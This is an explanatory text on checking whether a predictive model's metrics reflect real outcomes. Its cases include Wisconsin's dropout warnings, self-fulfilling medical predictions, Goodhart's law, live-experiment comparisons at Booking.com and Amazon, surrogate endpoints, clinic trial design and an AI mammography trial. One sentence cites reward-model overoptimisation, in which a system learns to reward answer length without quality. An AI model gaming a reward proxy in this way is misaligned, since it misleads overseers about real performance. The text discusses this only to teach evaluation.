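Wisconsin's education department has run a Dropout Early Warning System since 2012. It uses more than 40 facts about each student in grades 5 to 8, such as test scores and family income, to predict whether they will finish high school on time. School staff can log in to a website to see each student's score and a label of low, moderate or high risk. The department recommends that schools help high-risk students first but does not require it.

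Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, studied risk predictions for about 215,000 eighth-grade students. The risk labels separated the students well, with about 97% of low-risk students graduating on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and just under 70% of high-risk students. The AUC was 0.80.

The overall AUC did not show a problem with the order of the list. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, White students had an average score of about 0.35 and non-White students about 0.6. A low score means high risk, so a school working down the list would have reached the White students first, although both groups needed help equally.

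To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, comparing students whose scores were just on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high risk. These students were nearly identical except for the label, so any jump in graduation rates at the cut-off is probably due to the label.

The estimated effect of the high-risk label was an increase of about 5 percentage points in the chance of graduating on time, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 12. The interval is wide because only 1,888 students were close enough to the cut-off to include. The results are compatible with a slight harm, no effect or a large benefit, so the study does not show that the label had no effect. A 75% interval runs from about 1 to 9 points. A gain of 5 points would matter a great deal, since it is roughly the gap in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools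 at the 35th and 85th percentiles.

The estimate also covers only the effect of labeling students near the cut-off high-risk rather than moderate-risk. The effect might be larger or smaller for students at much greater risk, and the comparison cannot show how all students would have done without the system.

Only about two-thirds of school districts logged in each year, which may partly explain a small effect, although the estimate already leaves out districts that never logged in. Perdomo and colleagues suspect that many schools lacked the guidance or resources to turn a label into effective help. A school can check this by recording what help each labelled student receives. If students just above and below the cut-off receive the same help, the label has had little chance to affect their outcomes.

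The researchers also question whether schools needed individual predictions. They trained one model on everything known about each student and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as budgets and average test scores. They used each model to pick the 11% of about 40,000 other students with the highest predicted risk of not graduating on time. Of the students picked using individual data, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked using school data. If extra help raises every student's chance of graduating by 5 points, it produces the same number of additional graduates in either group.

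This argument depends on how the help works. Of every 100 students the individual model picks, 39 will not graduate on time, compared with 32 for the school model. If help prevented a fixed share of these failures, as the calls do in the clinic, using the individual model would prevent about a fifth more. But the students the school model picks have better attendance and test scores, so they may be easier to help.

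Targeting schools is cheaper and allows help that can't be given to one student at a time, such as smaller classes. Its main drawback is that it overlooks struggling students in good schools. It works in Wisconsin because poverty and low graduation rates are concentrated in a few districts. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of students who leave without a diploma. Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming the same would hold in places such as New York City.

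### Actions that change the outcomes used to judge a model

When a high-risk label works as intended, the student gets help and graduates, which makes the prediction less accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that the opposite can also happen, with a model harming patients and appearing to perform better as a result.

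One example is a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. It builds a model to predict who will survive for six months, and gives radiotherapy only to those with the best predicted chances. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it than slow-growing ones do.

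Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours but doubles six-month survival for fast-growing ones.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

When a model sorts patients into only two groups, the AUC is the average of recall and specificity, the share of negative cases that the model gets right. Here a positive case is a survivor. Before the change, 60 of the 100 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 60 of the 100 patients who died had fast-growing ones, so the AUC was 0.60. Afterwards, the figures are 60 of 80 survivors and 80 of 120 deaths:

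(60/80 + 80/120) / 2 ≈ 0.71

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's score rises because their deaths make the two groups easier to tell apart.

In the clinic, calls that prevent misses would lower the model's AUC as well as its precision. If the engineers treat each flag as a yes-or-no prediction, the AUC is 0.61 without calls and 0.56 if the calls prevent 100 misses. Managers who looked only at the AUC might withdraw a model that was helping to prevent misses.

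So whether a rise is good depends on what people did before. The table gives the rules for the simple case that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, where the model sorts people into two groups and either everyone or no one received the treatment beforehand.

| New policy | Treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat people likely to have a bad outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |
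| Treat people likely to have a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat people likely to have a good outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat people likely to have a good outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The clinic belongs in the first row and the cancer hospital in the last. Real cases are often less clear, because some people received treatment before and the population may change at the same time.

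Calibration can mislead in a similar way. Under the same assumptions, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model which is calibrated both before and after people start using it has changed no outcomes. Either people make the same decisions as before, or their new decisions have no effect. If half of the clinic's flagged patients still miss their appointments after staff start phoning them, the managers should suspect that the calls aren't working, even though a report might praise the model for staying accurate.

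Alerts can also change the records that define the outcome. In the 2026 study of Epic's model, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a test for infection and given antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to do both, which could turn a false alarm into a recorded case. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the new model's accuracy. But they found that sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier level, which makes a large effect less likely.

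To detect this kind of harm, a hospital should look at the outcomes of the people whose treatment changed. In the cancer example, survival halves among patients with fast-growing tumours, which is obvious to anyone who looks at that group separately. Other changes at the hospital could also lower survival, so van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to randomly chosen caregivers and comparing their patients with those of caregivers without it.

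### Goodhart's law

People can also raise a metric without improving the outcome. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the idea and Marilyn Strathern popularised it as a general warning about turning measures into targets.

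*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the four variants of Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished. Suppose the clinic's managers reward callers for the number of appointments patients confirm by phone.

| Variant | Why the metric stops tracking the goal | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The metric is the goal plus some error, so the best scores are partly luck | The caller with the most confirmations had an easy list that month |
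| Extremal | The link holds in the usual range but not beyond it | Shorter calls reach more patients, until they are too short to help anyone |
| Causal | The metric and the goal rise together without one causing the other | Organised patients tend to confirm and attend, but pressing others to confirm doesn't make them come |
| Adversarial | Someone manipulates the metric | A caller records unanswered calls as confirmed |

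Causal failures can affect language models too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example in which more informative answers tend to be longer. A system that learns to reward length will get longer answers that are no better.

How much damage regressional failure does depends on the error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the simplest case:

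metric = goal + error

If the goal and the error are both normally distributed and vary equally, half of any lead over the average is expected to be luck. For a caller with 20 more confirmations than average, skill is expected to account for 10 of them. Choosing the top caller still helps, but the expected gain is only half the caller's lead.

The result is worse when extreme errors are more common than extreme skill. Suppose a software fault occasionally adds 1,000 confirmations to a caller's total. The fault then almost certainly explains the highest total, and we can't infer that caller's skill from the ranking. For some distributions of this kind, the paper finds that score and actual value are negatively correlated among the highest scores, so choosing a higher score tends to mean choosing something worse.

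Roth's experiments document a case of regressional failure. He trained the same model ten times on each dataset, changing only the seed, a number that controls the random choices made during training, and kept the version with the best test score. This raised the reported AUC by an average of 0.045, with some increase on 92% of the datasets. The versions differed only by chance, so the gain was almost entirely luck. Choosing among different kinds of model by test score raised the reported AUC by 0.040, but part of that gain was real because some models suited the data better.

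The gain from choosing a lucky random seed disappeared in datasets with about 5,000 records, but half of the datasets had fewer than about 1,900. An increase of 0.045 in the score could easily put a model above a pass mark without preventing any missed appointments.

Testing on fresh data will show whether a model scored well by luck, but it may not show that a caller is falsifying confirmations, because the new records will contain the same kind of false entries. To detect those, the clinic has to compare confirmations with attendance.

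## Checking whether a metric predicts the outcome

Comparing confirmations with attendance shows the clinic whether it can trust one month's figures. Before the managers use a metric to choose between models, they also need to know whether models with better scores lead to fewer missed appointments. An organisation can test this directly by looking at past cases in which it changed a model, and comparing the change in the metric with the change in the outcome measure. The clinic has only one such case, but large internet companies have dozens because they routinely run live experiments that show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users.

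### Booking.com's comparisons

In 2019, three researchers at the travel site Booking.com published a comparison of this kind, covering 23 pairs of models, each with a new model and the one it would replace. The researchers scored classifiers by ROC AUC and rankers by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the right result comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. They then measured the change in a business metric, such as the conversion rate (the share of visitors who make a booking), in a live experiment.

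Most of the new models had better offline scores. But Data Science Central's *Surprise* reports a correlation of −0.1 between the offline gain and the business gain, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. With 23 pairs, the standard formula gives a 90% interval from about −0.44 to 0.26. This is good evidence against a strong link across these models, but not against a weak one.

Live results are noisy, which makes any real correlation look weaker. If half of the variation in the measured business gains were noise, a true correlation of 0.35 would appear as about 0.25, which is inside the interval. The pairs also came from different parts of the site, and the same rise in AUC could be valuable in one and worthless in another.

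The data also can't show how well offline metrics weed out bad models. According to the paper's description, reproduced in Motohashi's slides *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (2019), every new model was compared with one that had already proved its value in a live experiment. A model that ranked hotels at random would presumably score poorly offline and sell few rooms, but the comparison included nothing like it. The researchers call offline performance a "health check".

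They suggest four reasons why a better score might not help the business:

- **Value saturation:** Better predictions may have no more value to add. The clinic would reach this point if its list already included everyone whom a call could help.
- **Segment saturation:** Booking.com tests a new model only on users for whom it differs from the old one, and better models agree more often. Suppose the old model is right in 80% of cases, and the new one corrects half of its mistakes but makes new ones in 5% of cases. The two then differ in only 15% of cases, which leaves few users to test.
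- **Over-optimised proxies:** One model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a user was viewing. Users clicked on them, presumably to compare them, but the number of similar options seemed to put them off booking.
- **Unease at accurate predictions:** Users may find it unsettling if a site guesses too well where they want to go.

Value saturation is a reason to stop improving the model, but with segment saturation, there may be a real gain that the experiment is too small to detect.

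Speed may be another reason good scores don't bring the intended outcome. *150 successful machine learning models*, a summary of the paper, describes an experiment in which Booking.com deliberately slowed its site. Making the delay about 30% longer reduced conversion by about 0.5%. A more accurate but slower model could therefore lose bookings, and an accuracy metric would not show why.

### Other comparisons with live results

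Offline metrics were much better predictors at Amazon. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared 114 pairs of search models by interleaving, which mixes two models' results into one list and records which products customers buy. In 101 pairs, one model led to significantly more purchases than the other. The best offline metrics gave that model the higher score in 97% of those pairs, while guessing would be right in about 50%.

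The researchers tested 36 metrics on the same set of about two million searches. The metrics differed partly in which products they counted as relevant, and this had a large effect on how often they identified the winner.

| What made a product relevant | Share of the 101 winners picked |
|---|---|
| A customer bought it after that search | 94–97% |
| The number of units customers bought after that search | 94–97% |
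| Its estimated probability of purchase | 66–78% |

The metrics based on purchase probability were also slightly more likely to show a statistically significant difference between two models. A team that chose its metric for this sensitivity would have picked one that was worse at identifying the better model.

Amazon's results are compatible with Booking.com's because Amazon studied a single product, used a very sensitive kind of live experiment, and based its best metrics on purchases, which were also the outcome. The 97% figure excludes the 13 pairs without a clear winner, and the best figure for all 114 pairs was 94%. These figures show how often a metric picks the better model, but not whether a larger gain in the metric means a larger gain in sales.

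In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026) compared scores on five offline benchmarks with live results for 20 versions of a model that suggests code edits as programmers type. They analysed two phases of development separately, with at most ten experiments in each correlation. None of the correlations they highlight was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

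With ten experiments, a correlation must be at least about 0.65 to reach significance, even in a single uncorrected test, so this is only weak evidence that the benchmarks don't predict the outcome. A team needs about 29 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, which is more than Booking.com or GitHub had.

The correlations are still informative. Versions with higher scores on one benchmark showed users more suggestions, but users dismissed more of them, so the benchmark may partly measure how often a model makes suggestions. When a model more often made no suggestion on another benchmark, users kept more of its suggested code in the first phase but less in the second. The most promising benchmark estimated whether users would accept or reject a suggestion. A higher ratio of predicted acceptances to predicted rejections went with fewer live dismissals in both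 phases, with correlations of −0.71 and −0.45.

A change to the software around the model also had a large effect. When GitHub stopped showing users suggestions they had already ignored, dismissals fell by 22.4% with the same model. A benchmark that tests only the model would not have measured this improvement.

When an offline result and a live experiment disagree, the live experiment may be wrong. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, simulated 10,000 comparisons between two algorithms. The worse algorithm appeared better 27.5% of the time when they compared the average results of two randomly chosen groups, but only 9.1% of the time when they used an offline method that reweighted records from one algorithm to estimate the results of both.

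The reason is that the choice depends on the difference between two estimates, and

variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

Estimates from two separate groups of users have independent errors, so their covariance is zero. Two estimates from the same records tend to be too high or too low together, so much of the error cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. If each estimate has a variance of 1, the difference has a variance of 2 when they are independent but only 0.2 when their correlation is 0.9. This result shows why a team should check how precise a live result is before using it to reject a metric. It isn't evidence for metrics such as AUC, because the offline method estimated the outcome itself.

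### One model with five settings

Another drawback of comparing many models is that they usually differ in more than their scores. One may be slower, for example, or use newer data. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, avoided this problem at the online shop OTTO by using a single model with an adjustable setting.

The researchers trained a model to predict both which product a customer would click next and whether the customer would order it. A setting determines how much weight each goal gets, and engineers can change it without retraining the model. For two weeks in 2024, the researchers randomly split users into five equal groups and gave each a different setting. Together, the groups saw about 26.5 million recommendations.

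The researchers used three offline metrics. Recall@20 is the share of clicked products that the model ranked in its top 20. Order density is the share of those top-20 clicked products that customers later ordered. The third metric multiplies the two, giving the share of all clicked products that were both in the top 20 and ordered.

| Offline metric | Live outcome | Change in outcome for a 1% rise in the metric | 95% interval |
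|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@20 | Clicks per recommendation | +0.90% | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Recall@20 | Orders per click | −0.20% | −0.37 to −0.04 |
| Order density | Orders per click | +1.26% | 0.33 to 2.19 |
| Recall@20 × order density | Units sold | +0.76% | 0.56 to 0.97 |

A 1% rise in Recall@20 was associated with about 0.9% more clicks and a 0.2% lower conversion rate after a click. Orders equal clicks multiplied by the conversion rate, so they should rise by about 0.7%. A team that looked only at the conversion rate would have rejected the change.

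Random assignment gave the five groups similar customers and the same prices and promotions. The same model served all five groups, so the training data and software were also the same. Any difference in sales beyond chance must therefore come from how the setting changed the recommendations.

But the experiment can't show which property of the recommendations mattered. The settings that raised Recall@20 also lowered order density, so the two always changed together. If those settings also made the recommended products cheaper, price would correlate with sales just as well. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because the analysis treats each recommendation as independent, although many went to the same customers and there were only five settings. A completely different model might also improve Recall@20 without increasing sales.

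Many models have only one goal, so they don't have such a setting. For these, Wilm and Normann propose adding an artificial second goal that pushes the model towards treating all products alike. A team can then gradually make the model worse and see whether sales fall.

The clinic could do something similar by replacing a fifth of the names on its call list with random patients. Precision would fall from 50% to 42%, and under the original assumptions the calls would prevent 84 misses a month instead of 100. But the monthly number of misses typically varies by about 30 by chance, so the clinic would need years of data to detect a difference of 16, while a website with millions of users can run such a test in two weeks.

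### Surrogate endpoints and the surrogate paradox

Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial would take years to show whether a drug saves lives. They often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, a quantity that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Blood pressure, for example, can stand in for strokes. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a valid surrogate, which researchers usually summarise as four conditions:

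1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the true outcome.
3. The surrogate and the true outcome are related.
4. Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the true outcome doesn't depend on which treatment they had.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet because it requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. If it misses part of that effect, a treatment can improve a surrogate that goes with better outcomes and still make outcomes worse. This is called the surrogate paradox. One example comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, around 1990. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are linked to a higher risk of death, but drugs that suppressed them increased that risk.

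Suppose the clinic uses confirmations as a surrogate for attendance and tests a new phone script that presses patients harder to confirm. Staff try the old and new scripts on 500 similar high-risk patients each.

| | Present script | New script |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who confirm | 300 | 400 |
| Of these, patients who attend | 240 (80%) | 280 (70%) |
| Patients who don't confirm | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, patients who attend | 110 (55%) | 40 (40%) |
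| Total who attend | 350 | 320 |

Under both scripts, patients who confirm are more likely to attend. The new script produces 100 more confirmations, but 30 fewer patients attend. Patients who mention a problem under the present script get help with transport or a better appointment time, while many of them would confirm under the new script just to end the call.

The fourth condition fails here because patients who confirm attend 80% of the time under the old script and 70% under the new one. If the condition had held, 375 patients would have attended under the new script (400 × 80% + 100 × 55%).

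Precision can fail in the same way when the clinic compares models. A list of people like patient A has higher precision than a list of people like patient B, but using it prevents fewer misses. Checking the correlation between a metric and an outcome tests only the third condition, so it wouldn't rule out such a case.

The fourth condition is also difficult to check. Researchers need a trial that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and a small trial may fail to detect an effect that the surrogate doesn't capture. A surrogate that meets the condition for one treatment may not meet it for another that works differently, so one that works for phone scripts might not work for text messages.

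### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

An organisation that has run many live experiments can test a proxy by comparing, for each experiment, the effect on the proxy with the effect on the outcome. In *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, Tripuraneni and colleagues (2023) use past experiments to build a composite proxy, a weighted sum of several short-term metrics. They designed it for outcomes that respond slowly and vary a lot by chance.

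A proxy can be a better guide than the outcome itself if the outcome is noisy enough. If the noise is independent of the true effects, then

correlation of a measured effect with the true effect on the outcome = r × √(S / (S + N))

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the measured quantity and the true effects on the outcome. S is the variance of the true effects on the measured quantity, and N is the variance of the noise. When a team measures the outcome directly, r is 1.

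Suppose a proxy has an r of 0.8 and its true effects vary nine times as much as its noise, while the outcome's noise varies four times as much as its true effects. The table also shows results for an experiment with ten times as many users, which divides the noise variance by ten.

| Measured quantity | Small experiment | Ten times as many users |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Outcome | 0.45 | 0.85 |

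The proxy is a better guide than the outcome in the small experiment but a worse one in the large experiment. More data reduces the noise in the proxy but can't raise its correlation with the outcome above 0.8, because the two don't match perfectly.

A team can use both a proxy and the "north star", the metric that directly measures business success. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) derives a way to combine them. For a given number of users, the proxy should get more weight if the true effects of tested changes on it are more closely related to their effects on the north star. The paper also concludes that an excellent proxy is a reason to run more, smaller experiments when large ones are expensive.

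Past experiments can make a proxy look better than it is. Suppose a shop uses clicks as a proxy for sales and tests 50 changes that affect neither. In some tests, the group that sees the change will by chance include more keen shoppers, who click and buy more. Clicks and sales will therefore rise and fall together across the tests, even if clicks are a poor proxy. To avoid this mistake, *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* uses the relationship between the true effects on the proxy and the outcome, which analysts must estimate by separating out the noise from such chance differences.

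Past experiments are also a guide only to similar changes. If none of them tested a change like the hotel model that encouraged pointless clicks, clicks might look like a good proxy until someone built such a model. As Goodhart's law suggests, a team that selects models by a proxy for long enough is likely to find one that raises the proxy without improving the outcome, so the team should keep measuring the outcome in some experiments.

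### Estimating the effect of an updated model

A hospital may have only one trial to go on. Suppose it tested a diagnostic model in a randomised trial, and its engineers have since built a more accurate version. It can't repeat the trial for every update. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, show how to use the old trial to calculate the best and worst average outcomes the new model could produce. They run the new model on the records of the patients in the trial, and rely on two monotonicity assumptions, which say that an outcome can move in only one direction when something else changes:

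- **Correct predictions do no harm.** A patient does at least as well when the model's prediction is correct as when it is wrong.
- **People rely more on better models.** If two models make the same prediction for a patient, doctors are more likely to follow the one that performs better on that type of patient. The outcome is then at least as good if the prediction is correct, and no better if it is wrong.

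Suppose doctors in the trial used the old model for a yes-or-no diagnosis of 1,000 patients, and 846 of those patients recovered. The old model was right for 820 patients. The new model would have been right for 900, and it performs better on every type of patient. The table shows the limits that follow from the two assumptions.

| Which model is right | Patients | Recovered with old model | Fewest with new model | Most with new model |
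|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 800 | 720 | 720 | 800 |
| Only the new one | 100 | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| Only the old one | 20 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Neither | 80 | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| Total | 1,000 | 846 | 780 | 966 |

Under the assumptions, patients do at least as well as before when the new model is right and no better than before when it is wrong, but there is no limit on how large the benefit or harm could be. Even the 80 patients for whom both models are wrong could do much worse than before, because doctors may be more willing to follow a mistake by a model they trust.

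The recovery rate with the new model could therefore be anywhere from 78.0% to 96.6%. The old model's 84.6% is well inside this range, so an 8-point rise in accuracy doesn't guarantee that more patients will recover. The range would be narrower if the trial had tested several models. Zhang and colleagues also offer an optional assumption that can narrow the range using data from patients whose doctors had no model.

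The first assumption fails if doctors tend to do the opposite of what the model suggests. It also fails if a correct prediction leads to a harmful decision, as when the cancer hospital withheld radiotherapy from patients who were likely to die soon. The second fails if doctors' trust in the model doesn't match its performance. For example, doctors might ignore a better version because the old one gave too many false alarms, or might not know which patients the model works well for.

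A trial that includes at least two models can reveal some of these failures. To test the first assumption, researchers look at patients for whom one model was right and the other wrong. If patients did better on average with the wrong model, and the difference is too large to be due to chance, the assumption is false. To test the second, they look at patients for whom both models made the same correct prediction, and check whether those with the better-performing model did worse. There is a similar test for shared mistakes. Passing these tests doesn't prove the assumptions, which could still fail for some patients or for a future model.

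The method works best for diagnosis, where doctors can often find out later what was wrong with each patient. It requires that the prediction doesn't change the correct answer. The clinic can't apply it directly to its phone calls, because a successful call changes whether the patient attends.

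## Measuring the outcome in trials and live use

The clinic has no earlier trial to work from, so it must measure the effect of its calls itself. Organisations rarely do this. Flagel cites a review of 52 publications on predicting missed appointments, and another review that found only eight studies, seven of them randomised, on the effects of acting on such predictions.

### Four designs

The table lists four ways to measure an effect, from the cheapest and weakest to the most expensive and strongest.

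| Design | What the clinic does | What it can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Runs the model every day but doesn't show staff the list | Whether the model predicts well on live data | Nobody acts, so there is no effect to measure |
| Staged roll-out | Starts the calls in one department and adds others later | Whether misses fall more where calls have started | Departments may change for other reasons |
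| Regression discontinuity | Phones the top 500 and compares patients just above and just below the cut-off | Whether calls help patients near the cut-off | It leaves out patients at the top of the list |
| Randomised trial | Phones a random half of the flagged patients | Whether calls help flagged patients in general | Half of them go without a call during the trial |

Silent running costs little more than a month's delay, and a model that predicts badly on live data doesn't need a trial.

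A staged roll-out gives better evidence than comparing one place before and after a change. After New Jersey introduced an algorithm to inform decisions about detention before trial, the number of people detained fell by 67%. But Liu and colleagues warn that the effects of such tools are hard to separate from the effects of wider reforms made at the same time.

Comparing with a department that hasn't started yet helps with this problem. Suppose the skin department starts phoning patients and its miss rate falls from 10% to 8.8%, while the rate in the eye department, which makes no calls, falls from 10% to 9.7%. The estimated effect of the calls is the difference between the two falls, 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if both rates would have changed equally without the calls. Choosing at random the order in which departments start makes that more likely, but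 with only a few departments, chance still has a large effect on the estimate.

Regression discontinuity, the method researchers used to study Wisconsin's dropout labels, doesn't require the clinic to withhold any calls, but few patients are close to the cut-off. If the clinic counts 25 patients on each side every month, and calls would cut their miss rate from 30% to 18%, it needs about eight months of data to detect the difference.

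In a randomised trial, calls are assigned at random, so the two groups differ only by luck and by the calls themselves. Raji and colleagues suggest randomising individual cases or decision-makers. Randomising decision-makers makes more sense when a doctor who sees predictions for some patients might start treating the others differently. This approach usually requires more patients, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes.

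### The clinic's trial

A trial needs enough patients to tell a real effect from luck. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. If p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates they expect in the two groups, then

patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The table shows three trials the clinic could run. The last compares the model with the simpler rule of phoning people who missed their previous appointment, which has a precision of 30%. For trials that include all appointments, the table gives the number of appointments.

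| Comparison | Expected miss rates | Number per group | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls chosen by the model against no calls, all appointments | 9% and 10% | 13,500 | Nearly 3 months |
| Calls against no calls, flagged patients only | 30% and 50% | 90 | 11 days |
| Calls chosen by the model against calls chosen by the simpler rule, all appointments | 9.0% and 9.4% | 82,000 | 16 months |

The trial of flagged patients can be so small because it leaves out the 95% of appointments that the calls don't affect. Including them would shrink the fall from 20 points to one point, which is much harder to detect.

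*Reducing non-attendance in outpatient appointments* describes a pilot of this kind in two hospital services in 2019. A week before each appointment, researchers randomly assigned high-risk patients to a reminder call, with up to three attempts, or to no reminder. Callers encouraged patients to attend or cancel early. The clinic should decide beforehand how to count early cancellations, since they free the slot for someone else but leave the patient who cancelled without care.

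Ninety patients per group are enough only if calls prevent 40% of misses. If they prevent 22%, the clinic needs about 320 per group. A smaller trial would often show no significant effect even though the calls worked.

In the Zurich hospital's study, McMahon and colleagues found almost no difference in miss rate between the patients staff phoned and the others, but the 95% interval extends about 6 percentage points either way. The study therefore can't rule out that the calls prevented a fifth of misses, which would lower a miss rate of 22% by 4.4 points.

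The same study shows why the clinic should count every patient it tried to phone, not just those who answered. Patients who answered missed 18.4% of their appointments, while those who didn't answer missed 26.7%. The two groups combined did no better than the patients nobody phoned, so comparing only those who answered with those who didn't could mislead the clinic into thinking the calls prevented nearly a third of misses. The most likely explanation for the gap is that people who answer the phone also tend to turn up.

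A successful trial of flagged patients shows only that calls work on the people the model picks. Staff might have prevented just as many misses by choosing whom to call with the simpler rule. The third trial in the table would settle whether the model prevents more, but few managers would wait 16 months for it.

### Counting only the cases that a model changes

The clinic can make that comparison much faster by borrowing a method from Booking.com, which leaves out users whom a model could not have affected. *150 successful machine learning models* describes three versions of it:

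- If a model needs information that only some users have provided, Booking.com randomises only those users.
- If a model changes the page for only some users, analysts count only the cases in which it produced something to show, and show it to one group but not the other. They can add a third group for which the model never runs, to measure the harm done by slower pages.
- If a new model competes with an old one, analysts count only the cases in which the two disagree.

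The clinic could use the last version to compare its model with the simpler rule. Suppose 200 patients a month are on both lists, and 120 of them would miss their appointments. Staff would phone these patients either way, so including them doesn't help show which list is better. Each list also has 300 patients who aren't on the other. Of these, 130 on the model's list would miss their appointments, compared with 30 on the rule's list.

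The clinic randomly divides these 600 patients into two groups, following the model for one and the rule for the other. Following the model for all 600 would leave 108 misses (130 × 0.6 + 30), or 18%. Following the rule would leave 148 (130 + 30 × 0.6), or 24.7%. The trial needs about 590 patients per group, so it takes two months instead of 16. The 6.7-point difference applies only to these patients, who account for 6% of appointments. Over all appointments, the difference is 0.4 points.

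*Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (Das, Lee and Sinha, 2024) applies the same idea at Amazon, where experiments often have effects too small to distinguish from noise.

Wayfair, an online furniture shop, warns that if analysts choose the comparison group by a different rule from the treated group, the result may mislead more than a comparison of all users. If the clinic compared the flagged patients it phoned with everyone it hadn't flagged, it would find miss rates of 30% and 7.9%, and might conclude that phone calls make people stay away. To avoid this, it has to run the model for both groups and compare the flagged patients in each.

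### AI in breast cancer screening

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, measured more than the model's accuracy. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and highlighted suspicious areas. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or to the usual double reading.

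ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that, in the early results, radiologists' reading work fell by 44% and the number of cancers detected rose by 29%, with no increase in false positives. But finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help patients, because some of the extra cancers might have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm.

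The main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. These cancers are often more aggressive, and screening that finds dangerous tumours earlier should reduce them. The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 20%. To show that the new method was not much worse than the old one, the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the new method's interval cancer rate to the old one's had to be below 1.20.

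*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio is 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI system narrowly passed the trial's non-inferiority test.

ecancer describes this as a 12% reduction in cancer diagnoses in the years after screening. The trial doesn't establish a reduction, because the interval includes everything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. There were only 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other. To have an 80% chance of confirming a difference that small, researchers would need more than half a million women in each group.

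Sensitivity, the medical name for recall, is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. It was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, a statistically significant difference. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, and these extra detections raise sensitivity by themselves. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4% (338 / 431). Most of the improvement therefore reflects more detections, and later screening rounds are needed to show how many of these helped the women.

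The result is still a success for hospitals short of radiologists, because the system saved a lot of work and met its safety limit. The result comes from one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

### Medical advice from language models

Unlike the radiologists who used AI in their daily work in MASAI, most members of the public have no medical training, and a model that can produce the right answer may not help them find it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people descriptions of invented medical situations. Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama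 3 or Command R+) or any source they liked.

When tested alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. These participants did no better than people who used their own sources, such as search engines.

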